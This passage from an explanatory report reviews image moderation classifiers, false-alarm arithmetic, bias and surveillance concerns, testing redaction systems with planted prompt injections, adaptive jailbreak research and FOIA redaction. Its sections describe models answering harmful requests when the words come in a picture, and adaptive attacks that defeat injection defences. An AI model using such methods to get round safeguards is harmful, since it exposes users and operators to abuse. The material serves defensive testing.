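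Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 is not meant for pictures sent without a message and doesn't support AI-generated images. The message should also be in English, although *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that the training data included other languages. Screening a picture that a patient uploads to the help desk without a comment is therefore outside the model's intended use.

OpenAI offers a free moderation service that accepts text, pictures or both. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide for developers, lists 13 categories, but only six of them cover pictures:

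| Text and pictures | Text only |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
| Violence | Harassment |
| Graphic violence | Threatening harassment |
| Self-harm | Hate |
| Intent to self-harm | Threatening hate |
| Instructions for self-harm | Advice on illicit acts |
| | Advice on violent illicit acts |

If the clinic sends only a picture, the service returns a score of 0 in every text-only category, so a photo of a written threat gets the same harassment score as a blank page. A separate field in the result lists the kinds of input each score covers, and an operator should check it before treating a zero as a clean result. If the clinic runs OCR and sends the words along with the picture, the service can catch a written threat. This doesn't help with the skunk example, because the harassment score covers only the sentence, which is harmless by itself.

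OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures for text only. Each figure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Without equivalent figures for pictures, the clinic would have to measure accuracy on pictures itself.

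Google's ShieldGemma 2 takes one picture and a written policy, and answers whether the picture violates the policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) explains how it turns the answer into a score:

score = (e^(Y/T) + α) / (e^(Y/T) + e^(N/T) + 2α)

Y and N are the log-likelihoods the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", and T and α control how confident the score is. The operator sets the score threshold for a breach.

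Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on three categories. On its own test images, precision and recall were 87.6 and 89.7 per cent for sexual content, 95.6 and 91.9 for dangerous content, and 80.3 and 90.4 for violence. On an outside benchmark, relabelled to fit Google's policy, the F1 for sexual content dropped from 88.6 to 64.2. The paper treats harm from words laid over a picture as out of scope, so the clinic should treat the model as a picture-only classifier, even though it is built on a VLM.

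Newer models cover more of the exchange. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, trained SafeAtlas Guard on 1.5 million examples to judge a picture, a request about it, or a model's answer. It places each on a five-level scale from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. They compared it with other models on seven tests that involve pictures and four that use only text. The table gives the average F1 for unsafe content:

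| Model | Tests with pictures | Text-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 28.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8B version | 79.7 | 83.7 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard 4, because two of the picture tests appear to contain no user requests. Without those two, its average rises to about 54, still well below its score on text.

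Alibaba's PGuard uses a small classifier that reads the internal vectors of the VLM already processing the request, rather than a separate moderation model. *PGuard* (2026) reports that this adds 0.82 to 2.26 per cent to the running time of a large model. The classifier uses the VLM's own visual tokens, so the two can't receive different versions of a picture, but the operator needs access to the VLM's internals.

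PGuard's best average F1 was 0.836 for typed requests and 0.741 for requests with pictures. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.474 on requests with pictures. PGuard can also interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3 per cent within the first tenth of the text. OpenAI's service returns its scores only when the answer is complete.

### When a model refuses typed text but answers a picture

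Researchers have repeatedly found that a model may refuse a harmful request when it is typed but answer it when the same words appear in a picture. The accepted explanation is that safety training covered text more thoroughly than images. A model can learn to refuse certain typed requests without learning to refuse the same words when they arrive as visual tokens.

Moderation models show a similar weakness. All four models in the table do better on text than on pictures, with gaps ranging from 43 points for Llama Guard 3 Vision to 4 for SafeAtlas Guard. Wang and colleagues trained SafeAtlas Guard entirely on examples with pictures, which fits the explanation that training data causes much of the gap. Part of the gap may also come from the tests, since the picture and text tests contain different material and may not be equally hard.

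Some models may now refuse requests about as often, on average, when the text is in a picture as when it is typed. In the Cisco researchers' comparison, pictures of text had no clear advantage over typed text against any of the four models, though none of the four is a leading model today. Even a model with no average gap may refuse some requests only when they are typed.

The clinic can rely less on the model's training by transcribing the words in each picture and running them through the filter it uses for typed messages. It would still need a classifier that judges words and image together for cases like the skunk.

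### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) break its rules. Its filter has a recall of 95 per cent, so it catches 950 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless images, or 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged images, about 9 per cent, break the rules.

In general, if π is the share of images in breach, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

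share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The result depends as much on the images as on the filter. With the same recall of 95 per cent:

| Images in breach | False-positive rate | Breaches caught | Harmless images flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

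This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their images break the rules. In Google's test for violence, 32 per cent did. ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 80.3 per cent and a recall of 90.4 per cent on that test, which implies that it flagged about 10 per cent of the harmless images. At that rate, if only 0.1 per cent of the clinic's uploads broke the rules, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

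Ordinary photographs should cause fewer false alarms than images made to test a policy. *PGuard* reports that its versions flagged, on average, 0.11 to 0.60 per cent of requests in three public collections of harmless pictures. At 0.60 per cent, a million harmless requests would still produce 6,000 false alarms.

OpenAI's image classifier for child sexual abuse material, released in November 2026, provides some evidence from real services. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. That would nearly double the share of flags that are correct. At fal, one of the companies that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown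 abuse material. This figure covers only high-confidence flags, so it doesn't show how many abusive images the classifier missed.

### Thresholds, reviewers and appeals

A lower threshold catches more breaches but also flags more harmless images. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals and not as automatic decisions to block. It also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold that works now may need recalibrating later.

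Small differences between scores are unreliable. Wang and colleagues asked people which of two examples was riskier and compared the answers with their model's scores, which run from 0 to 100. People agreed with the model's order in 34.4 per cent of cases when the scores were less than five points apart, and in 96.6 per cent when they were at least 50 points apart. The clinic could therefore use two thresholds. It would hide pictures above the higher one until somebody has looked at them, and send the uncertain ones between the two to a reviewer without hiding them.

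A second check reduces the reviewers' work considerably. *PGuard* describes a filter that needs little compute, inspects everything and passes only what it flags to a slower model that reasons about it. Suppose the second model in the million-image example also has 95 per cent recall and keeps 5 per cent of the false alarms. About 902 correct flags and 500 wrong ones remain, so 64 per cent are right. At 30 seconds an image, reviewers need about 12 hours instead of 91. However, the system now misses 98 breaches instead of 50. The second model also has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will confirm many of the false alarms.

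ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that organisations can use OpenAI's classifier for abuse, the most serious material, only if they can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The center handles such reports in the United States.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Trained annotators were roughly 85 per cent accurate on Hateful Memes. If reviewers were equally accurate on all 10,940 flags from the single filter, they would uphold about 808 correct flags and 1,499 wrong ones. Most false alarms are probably easier to judge than those memes, but some harmless pictures would still stay blocked.

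An appeal lets the patient explain something the reviewer didn't know, for example that a nurse had asked for the photograph of a wound. The clinic should tell the patient which rule the picture supposedly broke, and somebody other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal. The clinic can't measure the filter's overall accuracy from appeals, because many people don't bother to appeal and nobody appeals when the filter misses abuse.

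A mistaken flag does more harm when it carries a penalty. Newsroom America reports that when ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child abuse material, OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. A service that imposed such a pause on every flag in the million-image example could lock out up to 9,990 innocent people.

### The surveillance objection

To find threats written in pictures, a filter has to read the words in every picture. Ms Reyes's handwritten test result would go through the same check as an abusive message. If the filter flagged the note, a reviewer would read it too. In the example above, most of the pictures that reviewers open are harmless.

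A filter's purpose is also easy to change. An operator can give ShieldGemma 2 a new policy or rewrite Llama Guard's categories without training a new model, although accuracy may suffer. An operator could therefore switch a filter from detecting threats to detecting criticism of the clinic.

One reply is that the help desk's assistant reads the picture anyway. This is somewhat persuasive, because the patient chose to send it there. But reading a note to answer a question is different from reading it to decide whether to report its author. The reply also doesn't apply to private messages or photo backups, which people haven't submitted for anyone to read.

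Another option is to search more narrowly. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Hash matching doesn't interpret the words or other content in a private photograph, but it can't find new abuse images or a newly written threat.

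An operator can also limit what happens after the check. The clinic could discard the transcribed words immediately, keep only the category and score, and hide personal data before a reviewer opens the picture. It should also tell patients which rules it enforces. These measures make moderation reasonable for a help desk or a public forum. They justify it less well for private messages, because users cannot confirm that the operator discards the words or stop it from adding categories.

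### Who bears the errors

A filter's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI's abuse classifier correctly flagged about 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the test. If the test images are representative, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children. Moderation can therefore be biased by failing to protect people as well as by blocking them unfairly.

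Rodriguez and colleagues still welcome the publication of these figures, because developers of comparable tools publish none and their tools may perform no better. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, teams without such figures set thresholds incorrectly and send human reviewers to the wrong cases. An operator who knows about the gap can lower the threshold for all images and pay for more review, but lowering it for only one group would require inferring each person's race.

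The greater danger with dialect is a false alarm. A spelling or phrase that is ordinary in one community may be rare in the training data, or appear there mostly in abuse. In an OCR-first filter, the OCR software may also "correct" an unfamiliar spelling into a different word. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may be biased towards certain demographic groups. It tried to reduce the bias with artificial sentences that attached the same insult to groups of people and to objects such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551.

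Reclaimed slurs are difficult to moderate because their meaning depends on who is speaking. A word that is abusive from a stranger may be friendly between members of the group it once insulted, and the picture and caption may not show who is speaking. Hateful Memes can't measure this problem because Kiela and colleagues removed memes with slurs, on the grounds that the words alone made them hateful. *Beyond Hate* (2026) distinguishes uncivil speech from intolerant speech, which could help, since a reclaimed slur may be rude without being intolerant. The clinic would still need reviewers who know how the community uses the word.

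Even a classifier that works as intended will often flag legitimate news and medical pictures. OpenAI's violence category covers any picture that shows death, violence or physical injury. The company's guide gives a frame from a war film a violence score of 0.86, and a news photograph of the same scene would fit the category equally well, as would a patient's photograph of a wound. Llama Guard's default rules also forbid AI models to give specialised medical advice, so a clinic's own assistant could be flagged for giving the advice it was set up to provide.

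Better accuracy wouldn't solve this, because the picture does match the category and only its purpose makes it acceptable. The operator has to write that purpose into the rules for each place where people can upload pictures. Where nurses ask for photographs of wounds, the clinic could switch off the violence category but keep the check for written threats. Its billing page could keep rejecting anything that isn't a document.

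## Testing the system and deciding whether it is safe to use

Someone at the clinic has to approve the system that sends pages to an outside model, and someone at the insurer has to approve the agent that reads them. Benchmark scores and system cards are based on other people's pages and settings, and the scores can be hard to interpret. LeakageBench, for example, reports a leak rate of at least 96.8 per cent for every detector. Both organisations need to test their own systems on their own kinds of document, and should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

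### Planting items and looking for them

The clinic can copy its real page layouts, fill them with invented patients, and plant identifiers and instructions for the model at known places. Each planted identifier should appear in only one carrier, so that a leak can be traced to that carrier. The instructions can be to add a meaningless code word to the answer, with a different word for each carrier.

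| Carrier | Planted identifier | Harmless marked instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Text layer | An invented name under a drawn rectangle | A code-word request that the page doesn't show |
| Image | A patient number in a photographed note | A code-word request on the note, clear in one copy and faint in another |
| Chart | A bar that describes one invented person | A code-word request in an axis label |
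| Metadata | An invented author's name | A code-word request in the title field |
| Resized copy | A name in the smallest print the model can read | A code-word request that is legible at only one size |

The test has to use the live system from upload to answer, with the same software versions and settings. Testers then search the file that left the clinic, the model's answer, the logs and any cache, allowing for misspellings. They also have to measure the redaction bars and the gaps.

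A model may obey a harmless request but refuse a harmful one. The code words therefore test whether a hidden instruction can affect the model's output, not how often a fraud would succeed. The insurer can estimate that better for its agent by replacing the payment tool with a dummy that records each attempted payment and pays nothing.

The testers should also run the pages containing planted code words with the protections switched off. If a code word doesn't appear in that run, its absence from the protected run is not evidence that the protections worked. Running the same pages through the protected system without the code words shows how many false alarms it raises and how many harmless words it hides.

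A document fails if any of its pages fails. If six pages leak in a test of 60 five-page documents, the leakage rate is 2 per cent by page but up to 10 per cent by document.

### What a clean result proves

If each page fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* pages all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, 300 pages would all pass about 4.9 per cent of the time. So if 300 pages are tested and all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, when every page passes, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of pages tested.

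| Pages tested, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Leaking pages this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

One failure in 300 pages raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and the clinic would need 473 pages with only one failure to bring it back to 1 per cent. If the developers fix the fault and rerun the same 300 pages, a clean result shows only that the fix works on those pages. The clinic needs to test new pages before it can claim a failure rate for the fixed system.

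The limit also applies only to pages like those in the test. If a tenth of the clinic's pages contain photographs, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 such pages. Even with no failures among them, the failure rate on pages with photographs could be as high as 9.5 per cent. The clinic should sample each kind of page separately.

Repeated runs on the same page provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different pages. Zhang and colleagues tested each defence in 540 runs per agent, with three runs on each of 180 pages. The pages combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three payloads, and a defence could perform differently against a seventh pop-up design. Pages from the same document are also often alike, so they should not be counted as independent tests. If a test finds no leaks in 60 documents of five pages each, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit (one-sided) on the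 share of documents that leak is 4.9 per cent, calculated from the 60 documents rather than the 300 pages.

### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker needs only one success. If an attack works with probability *q* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and about a 95 per cent chance in 150. These figures hold only if the tries are independent, which real tries rarely are. Resending an image that the filter always blocks will never work, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than these figures suggest. The insurer can reduce the number of tries, *k*, by suspending a sender after a few flagged files.

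A fixed test set can overstate how well a defence works. Its attacks existed before the defence, so the developers may have tuned the defence to stop them, and nobody learns from the attacks that fail and revises them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. These programs broke most of the 12 defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

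The defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching resisted fixed attacks far better than adaptive ones. Spotlighting marks untrusted content so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that content. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. In a competition, over 500 participants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

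These attacks used text, and Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources, so their figures don't predict how often a stranger's invoice will fool the insurer. The closest evidence for images is the pop-up benchmark, where SnapGuard lost most of its protective effect once the attacker could redesign the pop-ups.

Weaker attackers can adapt as well. The program in *AutoDojo* (2026) learns only whether each attempt worked and makes few queries, yet it succeeded more often than the fixed attacks against many defences that had looked strong. A claimant who finds out whether the insurer paid has much the same information. *AutoDojo* also found that defences worked best when the user's request specified exactly what the agent should do. The insurer should therefore ask its agent for four named fields rather than make a request like "deal with this claim".

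*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely got past.

An adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the attack program is poor. In *RAISED* (2026), which also introduces a defence, the attack program found no working injection for most combinations of model and defence. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. A buyer should ask a vendor whether the attack program could adapt to the defence, and whether the same program succeeded with the defence switched off.

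### What the law asks

A leak count gives the number of items that got through, while privacy law asks whether somebody could identify a person from what remains.

In the European Union, under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether a page is anonymous depends on whether anyone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering factors such as cost, time and available technology. The recital doesn't list items to delete, and a page that counted as anonymous ten years ago may no longer qualify. Matching the gap left by a redaction against a staff directory or reading values off a chart used to take patience, but an agent that can run code can now do either with little effort.

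Whether a redacted page is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable way to reverse the code, but remains personal data for the organisation that can. An invoice with "[PATIENT]" in place of a name would still be personal data for the clinic.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests testing against a "motivated intruder", a competent person with no specialist skills or inside access who searches public sources and asks people for information. In its advice on disclosure, it also tells organisations to check files for hidden data and make redactions irreversible.

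In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives clinics and health insurers two ways to de-identify patient data. Under Safe Harbor, they must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including those of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the reasons. A clinic can send an insurer an invoice that identifies the patient to get payment, but it needs to use one of these methods before publishing the page or sharing it freely as a test example.

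| Test | What it implies for images | What it implies for charts and maps |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Recital 26 | Faces, handwriting and the width of a gap all count if someone could plausibly use them | A mark that describes one identifiable person is personal data, even without a label |
| Motivated intruder | Someone should try to identify the people shown, using public sources and a current model | The tester should read the values back and compare them with other published figures |
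| HIPAA Safe Harbor | Full-face photographs, patient numbers and burned-in names must go, as must the relative's name | One patient's chart may show years but not months, and a dot map of homes fails |
| HIPAA Expert Determination | The expert has to consider what a model can infer from the rest of the page | Monthly bars may stay if the expert finds the risk very small |

Ms Reyes's chart therefore fails Safe Harbor without her name on it, because its bars show the months of her treatment.

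### Redacting public records with AI

The US government will soon have to decide whether AI is safe to use for redaction on a very large scale. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and agencies redact what the law exempts, such as private details. In September 2026 The Washington Post reported that agencies would use AI to suggest these redactions.

*Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how US agencies are reportedly adopting AI to handle these requests. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is acquiring a Google tool. The Interior Department uses Microsoft's tools, the Justice Department uses Veritone's, and the Department of Health and Human Services is developing one called FRED. Employees would still review the tools' suggestions. DHS planned to use AI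 by the end of September on files covering more than 10 per cent of its requests, or some 100,000 to 140,000 documents, according to 24matins' *L'IA va aider l'État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026).

Agencies do need help with FOIA requests. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) reports a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year. Across 25 departments and agencies, FOIA staff fell by 16 per cent and backlogs grew by 27 per cent. FOIA officers in the committee's focus groups said they wanted AI-assisted redaction.

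Critics worry more about excessive redaction than about leaks. David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". In FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that redaction is a legal question that AI isn't ready to handle. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expects a model trained on agencies' past responses to redact too much, as the agencies do. She also doubts that depleted offices have time to check the model's redactions.

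Published accounts of the DHS plan mention no commitment to report accuracy or page-level leakage. FedScoop reports that DHS classifies this use of AI as not high-impact, which exempts it from some of the government's risk-management requirements. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the lawyer Adam Marshall writes that the Justice Department has not issued the AI guidance that a FOIA advisory subcommittee called for in 2024. He wants each tool tested to see whether it helps agencies release more non-exempt information faster. None of the advisory committee's 11 recommendations would require agencies to publish error rates for AI.

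Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reported on HHS's tests on 30 November. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* says the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and applied 148,813 redactions. It also says the system left no name, personal address or identifying number visible on the pages that people reviewed. HHS doesn't say how many pages that was, and the strength of the result depends on the number. If staff checked 300 pages at random, up to about 130 of the 13,089 could still expose such information. If they checked 30, the limit is about 1,240.

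The overview also gives an error rate below 5 per cent but does not define an error. If the system missed 5 per cent of items, and the misses were independent, about 44 per cent of pages would leak information, assuming an average of 11 items a page. Far fewer would leak if the rate counted pages with errors, or if most errors were unnecessary redactions.

HHS says that analysts review and approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, reviewing 148,813 suggestions would take more than 200 hours, and it wouldn't reveal what the system missed. A useful report would give the number of pages that people read in full, how they chose them, the share of those pages with a missed identifier and the share of redactions with no legal basis. Sunshine Week's *AI Meets FOIA Law* (2026) proposes requiring the AI to redact a new copy instead of the original, list the exemption behind each redaction and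 follow a process that people can trace and correct. These requirements would make such a report easier to produce.

### What the approval covers

Approving a system for a limited use is often easier to justify than approving it for everything it can do. Suppose the clinic will accept leaks on no more than one page in 1,000. It needs to test about 3,000 pages of each kind without finding a leak. If it can't prepare that many photographed notes, it can approve the system for typed invoices and have a person redact the rest. Similarly, the insurer could approve its agent for reading invoices while employees continue to make the payments.

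The approval should name the model version, the software, the settings and the agent's tools, because the test covered only that combination.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model | Every planted instruction, with adaptive attacks, and what the model can infer from redacted pages |
| Resizer or size limit | Small print, and text that is legible at only one size |
| PDF parser, OCR software or provider's interface | The text layer, metadata, reading order and position of every redaction box |
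| Redaction tool | Copied text, hidden layers and gap widths |
| Agent's tools or permissions | Every planted instruction, using a dummy of the new tool |
| Kind of document | A new sample of that kind |

A provider may change its software without telling customers, so the clinic should also run a small planted set every day. If the failure rate suddenly rose to 14 per cent, a set of twenty pages would reveal the rise about 95 per cent of the time. A daily test of this size would usually miss a rise to 1 per cent, so the clinic still needs regular large tests.

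### Logs that don't become a second copy

An investigator needs to know which file the system processed, which software versions and settings it used, what types of item the detector found, and who approved the result. None of this requires the text of the items.

Some data that looks harmless can still reveal hidden information. A plain hash of a nine-digit patient number is easy to reverse, because a computer can hash all billion possibilities and look for a match. The clinic should use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, and store the secret elsewhere. The coordinates of a redaction box record the width of the name under it, so logging them can undo the protection of a fixed-size label.

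The stored copy of the image that the model received is as sensitive as the invoice. The clinic can encrypt it, let only investigators open it and delete it after a fixed period, such as 30 days. The clinic can keep everything from test pages with invented patients.

### After an exposure

In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that had a hidden sheet. The sheet listed the surnames, initials, ranks and roles of all 9,483 officers and staff. The file was online for only a few hours, but the police later said they believed dissident republicans had the data. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the force £750,000 and told public bodies to stop publishing original spreadsheets in response to such requests.

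As with the Epstein files, deleting the published file didn't delete anyone else's copy. An organisation in this position should act as if somebody has already saved it:

1. Stop the system and take the file down, but keep a secured copy and the logs for the investigation.
2. List the people affected and what a reader could learn about each, including from gaps and charts.
3. Change whatever can change, such as passwords, access keys and account numbers. If an agent acted on a planted instruction, revoke its access and try to reverse its payments.
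4. Ask search engines, archives, AI providers and known recipients to delete their copies.
5. Tell the regulator and the people affected. The GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the regulator, and requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. HIPAA requires notice to patients within 60 days of discovery.
6. Check other files that went through the same version of the system, since the same fault may have affected them.

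Names and diagnoses can't be changed, so the people affected may need practical help, such as safety advice or account monitoring. They can seek this help only once they know they are affected, which is a reason to tell them before the investigation is complete.

Replacing the file also carries a risk, because anyone who saved the old version can compare the two and use each added box to find something the clinic wanted to hide. The clinic should still replace the file to protect people from new readers, but it shouldn't publish a list of the changes. Before it restarts the system, it should add the failure to its planted items and test the repaired version on new pages.
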